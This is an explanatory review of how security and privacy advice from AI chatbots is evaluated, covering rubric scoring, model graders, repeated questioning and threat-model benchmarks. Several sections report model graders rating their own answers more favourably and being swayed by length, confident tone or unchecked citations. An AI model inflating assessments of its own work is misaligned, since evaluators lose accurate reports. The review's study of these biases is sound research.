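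Many of the criteria are negative. Each of these names a false or harmful statement that the experts expect some answers to make, and an answer earns the points only by leaving it out. Without negative criteria, a model could get full marks by listing everything that might be relevant, true or not.

A published example concerns Tor, a network that hides which sites a person visits by passing the traffic through several volunteers' computers. Some governments block it, so the Tor Project also runs bridges, which are entry points that don't appear in the public list. The user asks how a bridge can conceal the use of Tor if a government can simply request one too. The factual part of the rubric has five items:

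- It is difficult or time-consuming to get a complete list of bridges (+5).
- Add-on programs called pluggable transports disguise Tor traffic (+5).
- Governments can obtain bridges and block them (+3).
- Governments can easily block all bridge connections (−3).
- Bridges do not conceal a user's use of Tor (−5).

The first three are true and the last two are false. An answer can earn at most 5 + 5 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 21 points on these items.

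### What a fatal error costs

Let P be the total points for the positive criteria in a rubric and N the total for the negative ones, both counted as positive numbers. If an answer meets positive criteria worth A points and makes false statements worth B points, then

score = (A + N − B) ÷ (P + N)

For the Tor question, P is 13 and N is 8.

| Answer | Points out of 21 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All three facts and neither false statement | 21 | 100% |
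| Leaves out that governments can obtain and block bridges | 18 | 86% |
| All three facts, but adds that governments can easily block all bridges | 18 | 86% |
| All three facts, but adds that bridges don't conceal the use of Tor | 16 | 76% |
| Nothing relevant at all | 8 | 38% |
| Both false statements and no facts | 0 | 0% |

An answer that says nothing about Tor still scores 38%, because answers earn points for avoiding false statements. An answer that misses the three-point fact gets the same score as one that asserts the three-point falsehood, although the two errors can affect the reader very differently.

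The rubric omits a worse case. Suppose the answer gives the first two facts but also says that governments *cannot* obtain bridges. This may be the most dangerous thing an answer could say to somebody in a country that punishes the use of Tor, because it could lead them to rely on a bridge that the authorities have already found. But the negative criteria only cover answers that make bridges sound too weak, so this answer just misses the three-point fact and also gets 18 points.

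Meiklejohn and colleagues rewarded answers for avoiding false statements so that every score would fall between 0 and 1. If they had deducted points for false statements instead, the score would be (A − B) ÷ P. An empty answer would then get 0%, and the answer with the five-point falsehood would get 62% rather than 76%. The answers with the omission and the three-point falsehood would still tie at 77%, because enough correct statements can make up for a wrong one under any method that only adds and subtracts points. If one mistake makes a whole answer dangerous, the answer needs a separate verdict, such as the safe or not-safe mark that Prakash and colleagues gave.

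A question about deleting sensitive files illustrates the problem. The user moves files into an encrypted vault (a folder whose contents a program encrypts), locks the vault, deletes the password and then shreds the vault with a special tool. The user is fairly sure this is completely effective and asks only whether it is necessary. The method isn't effective, because moving a file into the vault leaves the original data on the disk, where recovery software may find it. The 18 models averaged 53% on this question. They described the strengths of encrypted vaults correctly but failed to say that the original data stays on the disk. Because the user didn't ask whether the method was safe, the models had to notice the false assumption without a hint.

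The published sample answer calls the method thorough, reasonable and valid, and never mentions the original files. It scored 24 out of 43 points, or 55.8%. It got all 13 points for delivery but only 11 of the 30 for facts, and three of those 11 were for avoiding a false statement. An answer with no facts and no faults would have scored 18 points, or 42%.

One rule reduced the penalty for the central error even further. An answer earns three points for putting the most important information first, and under the grading instructions it also earns them if a five-point falsehood comes first. The sample answer opens by telling the user that the method is thorough, so it lost five points for implying that the method is secure and gained three for saying so at the start. Endorsing a method that leaves sensitive files recoverable therefore lowered its score by two points out of 43, compared with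 the 26 it would have scored if it had given no verdict.

### The average and the low tail

The average HelpBench score across all models and questions was 82%, and the best model, GPT 5.0, scored 87%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 46% of GPT answers that passed on every criterion in *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*. HelpBench gives partial credit, including credit for saying nothing, while an answer in the earlier study had to pass on all four criteria at once, so the same set of answers could easily produce both results.

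Meiklejohn and colleagues pay more attention to the worst answers than to the average, since a person with a hacked account gets only one answer. They found that 14% of answers scored under 65%. The paper also rounds this to one in ten, though one in seven would be closer. GPT 5.0 scored under 65% on 156 of its 2,250 answers (7%), and Qwen 3, an older model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did so on 800 (36%). On 7% of the questions, all 18 models averaged below 65%, which suggests that they share some misunderstandings.

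The paper presents this low tail as incorrect and even harmful advice, and some of it clearly was. Asked how to hide from an abuser, one model suggested wearing a disguise to a shop because "abusers rarely go to stores midday." But the scores also depend on delivery, and the breakdown shows how much:

| Model | Overall score | Required facts included | False or harmful statements made | Delivery faults |
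|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.0 | 87% | 85% | 7% | 14% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 83% | 88% | 7% | 34% |
| Grok 4 | 83% | 89% | 9% | 34% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 80% | 83% | 11% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 | about 67% | 83% | 12% | 86% |

The last three columns give the share of the listed criteria that applied to the model's answers. Qwen 3 and DeepSeek 3.2 are almost identical on facts, but Qwen 3 scored about 13 percentage points lower overall because it had far more delivery faults, such as giving more information or more tasks than the question needed. Many of its 800 low-scoring answers were therefore probably too long rather than wrong. Qwen 3.6 Plus included more of the required facts than GPT 5.0 and made false statements at the same rate, but it scored four points lower overall. The two columns on facts are better evidence than the overall score of whether a model understands the tools it names, though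 long-winded answers do matter to someone in a crisis.

On average, the 18 models made about 9% of the false or harmful statements that the rubrics listed. The share of answers with at least one such statement is higher, because a rubric usually lists more than one. The Tor and vault rubrics, for example, each list two. If each had an independent 9% chance of appearing, about one answer in six would contain at least one.

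Whether some of the advice counts as a failure also depends on whose interests come first. The paper's examples of poor advice include tagging a company's support account on social media to get a response, and helping users get around a ban. Most of the researchers work at Google, and they object to tagging because it would not be sustainable if everybody did it. That may be true, but it might still be the best option for the person asking.

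### How far to trust the marks

Expert time is the main cost of both methods, but a codebook study needs it again for every new model. At a pace of 900 answers in six months, marking HelpBench's 40,500 answers by hand would take more than 22 years. With rubrics, the experts do most of their work once, and a model grader can then mark as many answers as the budget allows.

However, graders using a rubric can find only what its writers thought of. A cryptographer with a codebook can mark a recommendation to take secret keys from a public beacon as inaccurate even if nobody expected it, but graders with a rubric can catch it only if a criterion covers it. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't list every misconception. Seeing two model answers helped the rubric's writers anticipate real mistakes, but those answers came from 2025 models, and newer models may make different mistakes.

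The saving also depends on the model grader marking as an expert would. In HelpBench, its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the factual criteria, 0.78 on delivery and 0.85 overall. The factual criteria are easier to grade because the researchers wrote them to be decisive. If a criterion begins with "States that", the answer has to make the point fairly explicitly, while "States or implies that" lets the grader count a hint. The negative criteria in the Tor rubric use "States", so an answer that only implies the falsehood may not lose points.

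These correlations may be slightly too high, since the team revised the instructions by comparing the model's marks with the experts', and any later check on the same answers would favour the final version. As with AICrypto's graded proofs, a high correlation also can't rule out marks that are always a little too high. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how well AI agents investigate and clean up after a break-in, gives a fuller comparison between its model graders and a security expert, with a correlation of 0.96, a weighted kappa of 0.94 (which treats large disagreements as worse than small ones) and an average difference of only 0.15 points. Marks that were always too high would increase that average difference. Model graders can also favour their own answers, as *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found with GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1.

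Grades that perfectly match the experts' judgement will still be wrong wherever the experts are wrong. For *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020) asked 41 security professionals to rate 374 pieces of advice, with three experts rating each piece. The experts considered 89% of the advice useful, and between them they put 118 different items among the top five things they would tell a user to do. The set-up partly explains this, because each expert saw only 38 items on average and couldn't compare the whole list. But some of the ratings are hard to reconcile. The experts' median estimate was that encrypting a hard drive reduces a user's risk by 5% and that unmounting encrypted disks (disconnecting them so that nobody can read them without the key) reduces it by 50%, though unmounting only helps people who have already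 encrypted something.

High agreement among graders doesn't guarantee that they are right. All three experts who rated the advice to change passwords only if they have been compromised called it harmful, and their median estimate was that it would increase the user's risk by 30%. NIST was already recommending this practice, so by its standard all three were wrong. They would have marked down a model for following the newer guidance.

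Asking graders to work from authoritative sources helps, as long as the sources agree. In November 2025, more than 80 security professionals signed an open letter against outdated security advice. CyberScoop's article on the letter, *This campaign aims to tackle persistent security myths*, gives avoiding public Wi-Fi as an example of old advice that most experts consider rooted in myth. *Google urges users to avoid public Wi-Fi* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Google told phone users the same month to avoid public Wi-Fi whenever possible. Graders who relied on different sources here would disagree about whether to pass an answer that recommends avoiding public Wi-Fi.

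Good security advice also changes over time. *Replication* (Ortloff, Tang and colleagues, 2025) repeated a 2015 survey of security experts and ordinary users, and found that over the ten years two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) had become much more popular and antivirus software less relevant. Operating systems now include their own protection. A good answer today would lose points under a 2015 rubric that gave five points for recommending an antivirus program. Instructions for a particular app can go out of date within months, so Meiklejohn and colleagues left out questions that depended on a specific version.

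Google's *Help-seeking and help-giving*, the public release of HelpBench, contains the questions, the rubrics, the scoring code and the answers that experts marked, with their verdict on each criterion. Other researchers can therefore update a criterion when the advice changes, or rescore the expert-marked answers under a rule that fails any answer with a fatal error. If they change a rubric, they would have to mark the old models' answers again before comparing them with newer models' answers, because adding or removing a criterion also changes the maximum score.

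## Using models as graders and repeating the questions

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so one answer per question is weak evidence of what the next user will read. Asking every question ten times produces ten times as many answers to grade, so large studies that repeat questions usually have language models do most of the grading.

*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, used both repeated questions and model graders. The researchers took their questions from WildChat, a public collection of 3.2 million conversations between people and chatbots. After they removed duplicates, overlong texts and non-English texts, 1.7 million prompts remained. Two models classified these, with a third to break ties, and identified 14,727 about digital security or privacy. On 500 prompts labelled by two researchers, this method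 had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.86, so it missed about one in seven security or privacy prompts but rarely included unrelated ones.

Many of the 14,727 prompts asked for code or for a letter to a company, so the researchers read 1,659 prompts to find 270 that asked for advice, 30 in each of nine categories. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each drafted a checklist for every question, and two researchers merged the 540 drafts into 270 checklists of yes-or-no items. For example, one question is about a web address that begins with PayPal's name but ends with another name, and one item on its checklist is whether the answer explains that the last part identifies the real site.

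Five models then answered each question ten times. Three of them, GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.7, also scored each of the 13,500 answers from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the three scores.

| Answers by | Average score | Questions averaging at least 7 | Marks from Claude 4.7 | Marks from Gemini 3.1 | Marks from GPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 8.67 | 98% | 8.27 | 9.04 | 8.71 |
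| Gemini 3.1 | 8.52 | 94% | 8.20 | 9.11 | 8.24 |
| Claude 4.7 | 8.47 | 91% | 8.24 | 8.84 | 8.32 |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 77% | 7.49 | 8.37 | 7.85 |
| Llama 4 | 6.71 | 47% | 6.34 | 6.84 | 6.94 |

On this scale, 7 or 8 means good but improvable, and 5 or 6 means fair with some issues. The three commercial models had an advantage because they could search the web and the other two apparently couldn't. Many of the lowest marks went to answers that got a single checkable fact wrong, which a search might have prevented. Llama 4 said that Google Workspace can automatically delete inactive accounts, which it can't, and mistook "dox" (to publish someone's private details) for the antibiotic doxycycline.

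Several checklists also required the model to refuse to help, for instance when someone wanted to get round a ban, but the graders didn't always agree on what counted as helping. In one set of ten Llama 4 answers, GPT 5.5 found forbidden workarounds in five, Gemini 3.1 in three and Claude 4.7 in one.

### Graders that favour their own answers

The Carnegie Mellon researchers first used GPT 5.5 as the only grader. They added the other two after noticing that GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each gave their own answers the highest average mark. Averaging the three graders' marks reduces this self-preference but doesn't remove it, since a third of each model's score still comes from its own grading.

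The effect is large enough to change the order of the models. Gemini 3.1 came second overall only because of the marks it gave itself. When GPT 5.5 graded Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.7, it gave Claude the higher score, 8.32 to 8.24. GPT 5.5's first place is more secure, because Claude 4.7 scored it above Gemini 3.1 and Gemini 3.1 scored it above Claude 4.7. All these differences are small compared with the gap between these three models and Llama 4.

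Whether a model puts itself first is a poor test of bias anyway. The best answers ought to come first, and a weak model can flatter itself without getting near the top. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided this problem by comparing different graders' rankings of the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and then each ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. For each answer,

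self-preference = average rank from the seven other graders − rank from the model that wrote it

A positive value means that the model placed its own answer closer to first than the other graders did. All eight models had positive values, averaging 1.22 places and ranging from 0.32 for the smaller of two Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That Qwen model ranked its own answer above a competitor's only 18.8% of the time, so a simple count of wins would not have shown its bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but the other graders also ranked its answers highest, and its self-preference was 0.97.

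Two obvious remedies barely reduced the graders' preference for their own answers. The graders didn't know who had written the answers, and telling them reduced the bias by only 0.09 places. When Ansari and colleagues dropped the five marking criteria for a sample of 100 questions, self-preference was 1.26 places, about the same as before. The graders seem to respond to something in the answers themselves, perhaps the style or the choice of evidence. Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that models disagree about their own work but doesn't yet show whose judgments are right.

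A program can settle that question if the criteria are objective enough. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. They counted how often a grader passed an answer on a criterion that the answer had failed, and divided the rate for the grader's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. On the programming tests, eight of the twelve graders had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, but it was also the most accurate grader, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so the errors behind that ratio were probably rare.

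On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model gave itself nearly 11. The reference was a majority vote of five models, not expert opinion. Self-preference was stronger on negative criteria, which HelpBench uses to catch false statements. Pombal and colleagues also found that a majority vote of graders from five model families reduced the bias on objective criteria but didn't eliminate it.

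### Errors that nobody listed

The Carnegie Mellon researchers warn that their scores will be too low if a checklist omits a good point, because answers that make the point get no credit. Like HelpBench's rubrics, a checklist can also miss an error nobody expected. If the items for a question about encryption keys required only unpredictable numbers, a sufficient length and a trustworthy source, an answer that recommends the NIST beacon would pass all three.

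The study has some protection against this. Its instructions tell the graders not to limit themselves to the checklist, many of the checklists include a general item on factual accuracy, and the graders could search the web. But an unlisted error lowers the score only if the grader recognises it, and a model that can state a primitive's conditions may still fail to apply them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of model grading, similarly argues that a model's own performance on a task may limit its validity as a judge of that task. If all three graders make the same mistake, averaging their marks won't reveal it.

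The researchers also read 2,700 of the answers themselves. They chose the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring answers for each combination of grader, model and category, so they checked only the extremes.

Experts can also correct the grader before it does most of the marking. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this with reports on real attacks from the daily work of Microsoft's threat analysts. In one part of the test, models had to explain who was behind an attack and how it had happened. Senior security experts helped to draft the marking criteria, to get closer to analysts' judgement than text-similarity scores do. GPT-4o then marked each text from 1 to 5 for relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, clarity, coherence and attribution. The experts reviewed the grader's verdicts and stated reasons for about 100 articles and explained its mistakes. After two rounds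 of revised instructions, they agreed with more than 95% of its verdicts.

The 95% figure probably overstates how well the grader performs. The experts reviewed its verdicts instead of marking the texts independently, and the figure isn't corrected for chance. The paper also doesn't describe a final check on new articles. Still, unlike a fixed checklist, the experts' comments could reveal errors that nobody had thought to list.

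Separate marks also help expose polished but unsound writing. When a version of GPT-4o mini with extra security training described the attackers, it averaged 3.70 for clarity but 2.41 for accuracy and 1.76 for comprehensiveness. A single overall mark would have hidden much of that difference.

### Length, confidence and citations

Clear writing is a merit, but model graders may also reward features unrelated to whether the advice is right. Researchers have studied length the most. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average. This alone doesn't prove a bias, because longer answers may contain more useful material.

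In *Judging the Judges* (2026), all the graders usually preferred the longer answer when it was more complete. When the extra length was filler, the Llama and Gemini graders still favoured the longer answer, by 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. Claude slightly favoured the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was almost neutral.

Human graders also show length bias. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, the bias was 17.3% for model graders and 12.9% for human ones. The effect is small in some technical subjects. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found correlations of at most 0.15 between length and score, so length accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in scores.

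A confident tone also seems to raise scores. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven models graded hedged and confident versions of job interview answers, and the confident versions scored 0.41 to 1.30 points higher on average. One pair of answers explains Big-O notation, which describes how a program's running time or memory use grows with its input. The hedged answer says that programmers use it mainly for the worst case, while the confident one drops "mainly". The hedged answer is more accurate, because programmers also use the notation for average cases. Advice about primitives has the same problem, because its qualifications are often the conditions that make a primitive secure.

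*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two competing answers more assertive. This shifted the probability of the verdict by 4 to 11 percentage points under an ordinary grading procedure. One alternative procedure cut the shift to 2 points or less, but another raised it to between 8 and 14 points.

Citations can make graders favour an answer even when nobody checks them. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), four model graders favoured answers with more varied citations by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points, a stronger preference than people showed, although the models could not look up the sources. The number of citations had less consistent effects. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and model graders. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*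 (2025) warns that an answer that invents a telecoms standard might outscore a correct one that cites nothing. Labels can also affect grading. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled only as a human's.

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of technical vocabulary by giving graders the same advice in plain words and in expert terms. The closest evidence comes from questions about pictures. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that graders preferred the more informative of two answers even when it was wrong. The more informative answer was wrong in 32% of the original test pairs, so a grader that always picked it would have scored 68%. The graders chose correctly more than 65% of the time. When the researchers changed the data so that the more informative answer was wrong in half the pairs,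 accuracy fell to slightly better than guessing. A grader could likewise do well on ordinary security answers, where detail and correctness usually go together, but fail on the detailed wrong answers that matter most.

Strategies for reducing a grader's bias have to be tested on that particular grader. In *Judging the Judges*, the largest gain from such a strategy was 11.5 percentage points, for Claude, but Gemini Pro and GPT-4o showed no statistically significant improvement.

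### Ten answers to the same question

The Carnegie Mellon researchers also used their ten runs to measure how consistent a model's answers were. Whenever a grader answered "yes" to a checklist item, it had to quote the sentences that justified this. The researchers pooled the three graders' quotes for each answer, then compared the ten answers to each question in pairs, 45 in all. For each pair, a smaller language model estimated whether the quotes from each answer entailed those from the other, meaning that if the first were true, the second would have to be true as well. If the average over the 45 pairs was above 0.5, the researchers counted the question as consistently answered.

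Llama 4 answered the most questions consistently, 263 of 270, although it had the lowest quality scores. GPT 5.5 was consistent on 262, Gemini 3.1 on 255, Claude 4.7 on 249 and Qwen 3 on 242. A model that makes the same mistake ten times also counts as consistent, so the answers still have to be checked for correctness.

The test is also fairly lenient. If each pair scored either 1 or 0, a model could recommend one thing in seven runs and the opposite in the other three and still pass, because 24 of the 45 pairs would agree (21 among the seven and 3 among the three). The comparison also normally leaves out false statements that satisfy no item, because the quotes only support items that the answer satisfied. Part of Llama 4's consistency may therefore be consistency in what it got right.

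An answer can get a near-perfect mark and still contain a false statement about a security tool. Claude 4.7 gave two answers to a user who thought that HTTPS makes a site safe, and both scored 9 or more. One said that HTTPS guarantees encryption and a check that the site controls the domain name it claims. The other said that HTTPS means only that the connection is encrypted. The second answer is wrong because HTTPS does include the domain check, and without it an eavesdropper could pose as the site and receive the encrypted data. The practical harm is small, since both answers correctly warned that fraudulent sites use HTTPS too. According to the paper's appendix, its examples come from outside the formal evaluation set, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

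### Being right every time

Averages can hide a bad run. A model that scores 8 on nine runs and 1 on the tenth averages 7.3, so the question still counts towards the 98% or 47% in the table of scores. But one user in ten would get useless or harmful advice.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how often models are right every time. Their 544 questions aren't about security. They cover tasks that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture or following a simple rule, and come in 136 families of four closely related versions. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. Besides pass@4, the researchers report pass^4, the chance that all four answers are right. If c of the six answers are correct, then

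pass^4 = C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

| Correct answers out of 6 | One try | At least one of four right (pass@4) | All four right (pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |

The strictest score requires a model to answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on this score. Small differences between models on a single try became large on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try (91.2% against 97.8%) and by 29.4 points on the strict score (63.0% against 92.4%).

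These results probably make the models look less reliable than they are on everyday questions, since the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Most of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which matters little for written security advice. On the families without pictures, the top nine models scored 83% to 97% on the strict score. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, but nobody asked them the same questions again to check their consistency.

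The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* have definite answers, so responses to them are much easier to mark than advice. A second model reviewed the answers that the grader had marked wrong and flagged only 3% of them as possibly acceptable. Nobody reported a similar review of the answers marked right.

Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the 18 models' shortfall on the strict score to questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half to questions that it got right only some of the time. Repeating a question can reveal errors that come and go, but the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, mostly got the same questions wrong each time. If its mistakes had fallen at random, its strict score would have been about 70% (0.978¹⁶) instead of 92.4%. Giving it four tries at a question instead of one raised its success rate only from 97.8% to 97.9%, so asking again after a wrong answer would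 almost always have produced another wrong one.

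## Scoring a complete threat model

A checklist for a question about HTTPS can be short, because a good answer covers only a few points. A complete threat model may list dozens of threats, and two competent analysts will write different lists for the same system. Researchers have scored threat models by comparing them with experts' reference models, with the lists that novices and experts produce when given the same task, and with the known vulnerabilities of deliberately flawed programs. They have also had experts read and judge them. Each method measures something different, so a threat model can score well on one and badly on another.

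### Coverage of an expert reference

Munshi, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *ACSE-Eval*, spent more than 2,500 expert hours on a reference set of 100 system designs, or about 25 hours per design. All the systems run on AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service, and they range from simple websites to services spread over several regions. The team prepared each one in three steps:

1. A security engineer had an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet draft the design, and a software engineer checked that it was practical.
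2. Two security engineers worked out the threats together and linked them to standard catalogues of threats and weaknesses.
3. Another agent wrote the code that sets up the system, and the team ran it in a test environment and corrected it until it worked.

Six models then read the code and wrote their own threat models. Some runs also included a description of how the components connect, and some included three finished examples. The main score, coverage, is the percentage of reference threats that the model's list includes (recall). The table gives the lowest and highest averages over the four combinations.

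| Model | STRIDE | OWASP Top 10 | MITRE ATT&CK | Weakness codes | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95–99% | 82–90% | 43–50% | 35–39% | 0.75–0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93–98% | 84–89% | 46–47% | 32–38% | 0.74–0.76 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94–96% | 68–75% | 36–43% | 31–34% | 0.74–0.75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80–89% | 70–75% | 36–42% | 24–28% | 0.80–0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 61–84% | 42–62% | 17–27% | 18–25% | 0.64–0.81 |
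| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20–58% | 15–41% | 8–19% | 7–17% | 0.59–0.63 |

The OWASP Top 10 groups the most serious risks to web applications under ten headings. MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of techniques that real attackers use. The weakness codes come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of types of software flaws. ATT&CK and CWE each have hundreds of entries.

The student teams that Scandariato and colleagues studied found about 36% of the threats in their reference catalogue. GPT-4.1's 95 to 99% coverage probably measures something different. Munshi and colleagues don't explain how they decided that a model's threat matched a reference threat. They seem to have compared category labels, because coverage drops as the number of available labels grows, from six STRIDE types to ten OWASP headings to hundreds of techniques and codes.

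If the matching did compare only threat types, a model could get full marks for STRIDE by naming all six. Suppose a threat in the reference is that anyone on the internet can read a photo store because its access settings are wrong, and it is labelled information disclosure. An answer about stolen database backups with the same label would count as a match. So would "attackers may obtain confidential data", which is true of almost any system.

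The low scores for ATT&CK and CWE may understate the share of threats found, for a similar reason. CWE has separate codes for improper access control (284) and improper authorization (285), so an answer could describe the right flaw but lose the point for giving the other code. The true share could therefore be well below the STRIDE figure and well above the CWE figure.

Another score is the percentage of AWS services in the reference threat model that the language model also identified. GPT-4.1 scored only 45 to 56%. It is harder to score well here with generic text because an answer has to address the actual system, but naming a service doesn't prove that the stated threat to it is real.

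These coverage scores can't show whether a model made up threats, because invented entries don't lower recall. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored lower when it was given examples. Munshi and colleagues attribute this to more hallucination, but they didn't measure precision, which they would need to show it.

### When the label itself is in dispute

Scoring by label also assumes that each threat has a correct label. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) tested labelling on its own by giving five models the names of six threats to 5G mobile networks and asking which STRIDE types applied to each. That makes 36 yes-or-no decisions, 14 of which should be yes according to the researchers' earlier classification.

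The models averaged 63% accuracy without examples or internet access and 71% with both. These scores are worse than they look, because a program that always answered "no" would be right 22 times out of 36, or 61%. A program that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 39% and a recall of 100%. Its F1 score would be

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.39 × 1 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 56%

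and without help the models averaged only 52%.

But some of the models' errors are easy to defend. In one threat, an attacker impersonates the part of the network that registers phones. Every model called this spoofing, but the reference lists only information disclosure because it takes the viewpoint of the phone's user, whose data the attacker obtains. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy attribute the mismatch to the models taking the wrong perspective, though they acknowledge that their own classification may not be the only valid one.

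More worryingly, the models failed to follow a threat through to its consequences. They nearly always labelled eavesdropping only as information disclosure. According to the mobile standards body 3GPP, eavesdropping on this connection can also lead to spoofing and tampering, because the connection lacks confidentiality and integrity protection.

Worked examples raised the scores, but they practically gave away the answer for one test threat. In that threat, an attacker forces a phone to use weaker security during a handover between base stations. The examples included the same attack on another connection, with the same three labels. With these examples, all five models got the threat completely right without searching the internet.

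Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, repeated the test with eight small Llama models, four of which had extra training on telecoms or security texts. They tried 52 configurations with different prompts and randomness settings, and multiplied each F1 score by the share of usable answers. The best result was 68.75%, but it will be partly due to luck because it is the highest of 52 scores, each based on only 36 decisions.

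The extra training didn't consistently help. Pourhanifeh and colleagues suggest that the task requires a model to reason about a threat's effects as well as recognise security terminology. That would fit the pattern of models defining a concept correctly but failing to apply it. However, the largest of these models had 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

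Recall alone can be misleading. One of the smallest models selected 29 of the 30 possible labels across the five threats for which it gave a usable answer, so its recall was 100% but its precision was 45%. In some other answers, a model explained a threat as spoofing but labelled it tampering. Pourhanifeh and colleagues reviewed every answer by hand and counted such contradictory answers as unusable. A program that read only the labels could have marked some of them correct.

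The researchers also gave the models fuller descriptions than in the 2025 study. Three of these contain correct labels, so models that still missed those labels had failed at something close to reading comprehension. The description of impersonation includes the disclosure of sensitive user information, the description of eavesdropping includes spoofing and tampering as possible results, and another includes an escalation of privileges.

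### Similar wording is not correctness

Researchers can avoid labels by comparing the texts themselves. Munshi and colleagues calculated two scores of this kind. One of them, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If L is the length of that sequence, R is L divided by the length of the reference and P is L divided by the length of the answer, then

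ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × P ÷ (R + β² × P)

Munshi and colleagues set β to 1.2, which gives R slightly more weight than P.

Suppose the reference says "The program must not use public beacon values as secret keys", which has 11 words. An answer that leaves out only "not" shares the other ten words, so R is 10/11 and P is 1.

| Answer | Words in the shared sequence | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "The program must use public beacon values as secret keys" | 10 | 94% |
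| "Never encrypt the file with numbers that everybody can read" | 1 | 9% |

The dangerous advice scores ten times as high as the sound advice.

The other score uses embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow, and it gives texts with similar meanings arrows that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

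similarity = E(X) · E(Y) ÷ (|E(X)| × |E(Y)|)

where E(X) is the arrow for the reference and E(Y) the arrow for the answer. Two arrows in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

This method should score the paraphrase more fairly, but it would probably also give the negated sentence a high score, since both sentences share a topic and nearly all their words. The researchers compared whole threat models, so one reversed sentence would hardly move the arrow. All of this is inferred from how the two scores work, as Munshi and colleagues didn't test any negations.

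Their results show that the embedding score can barely change when a threat model loses much of its content. When Claude 3.5 Haiku received three examples along with the description of how the components connect, its STRIDE coverage fell from 58% to 20%, but its embedding score fell only from 0.63 to 0.59.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest or nearly the highest embedding scores, but covered fewer STRIDE threats than three of the other models. When given no examples, it had high embedding similarity and slightly lower ROUGE-L, which Munshi and colleagues interpret as a sign that it might have found the right threats and phrased them differently. That is possible, but a model that wrote about the right topics and got the threats wrong could produce the same two scores.

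### Novices and experts on the same task

A reference threat model doesn't show how well another person would have scored against it. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes four baselines built from the work of novice and expert human threat modelers. It compares them with 56 threat models from six tools based on language models, using two applications that identify people by biometric features.

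The tools' threats somewhat resembled those that people had found, but the tools performed poorly by comparison, especially on expert-level threats. This result is more useful than a single coverage figure because it shows where the tools are weakest. A tool that mostly finds the threats a beginner would list adds little for a team that already has an expert.

The tools' prompts and the model's own reasoning ability contributed about equally to the differences between tools. A bad result for one tool is therefore weak evidence about the model inside it. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Appsec Roundup* (2025), Shostack welcomes a new threat modeling benchmark, TM-Bench, but similarly warns that very small changes in wording can alter what a model produces.

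Mollaeefar and colleagues matched the threats automatically, using the same kind of embedding model as ACSE-Eval. This makes it feasible to compare 56 threat models with four baselines, but it may pair threats that share a topic and differ in substance. Such errors would tend to raise the tools' scores, so they wouldn't explain the poor results. However, automatic matching could also miss a correct threat in unfamiliar wording, which would lower the scores.

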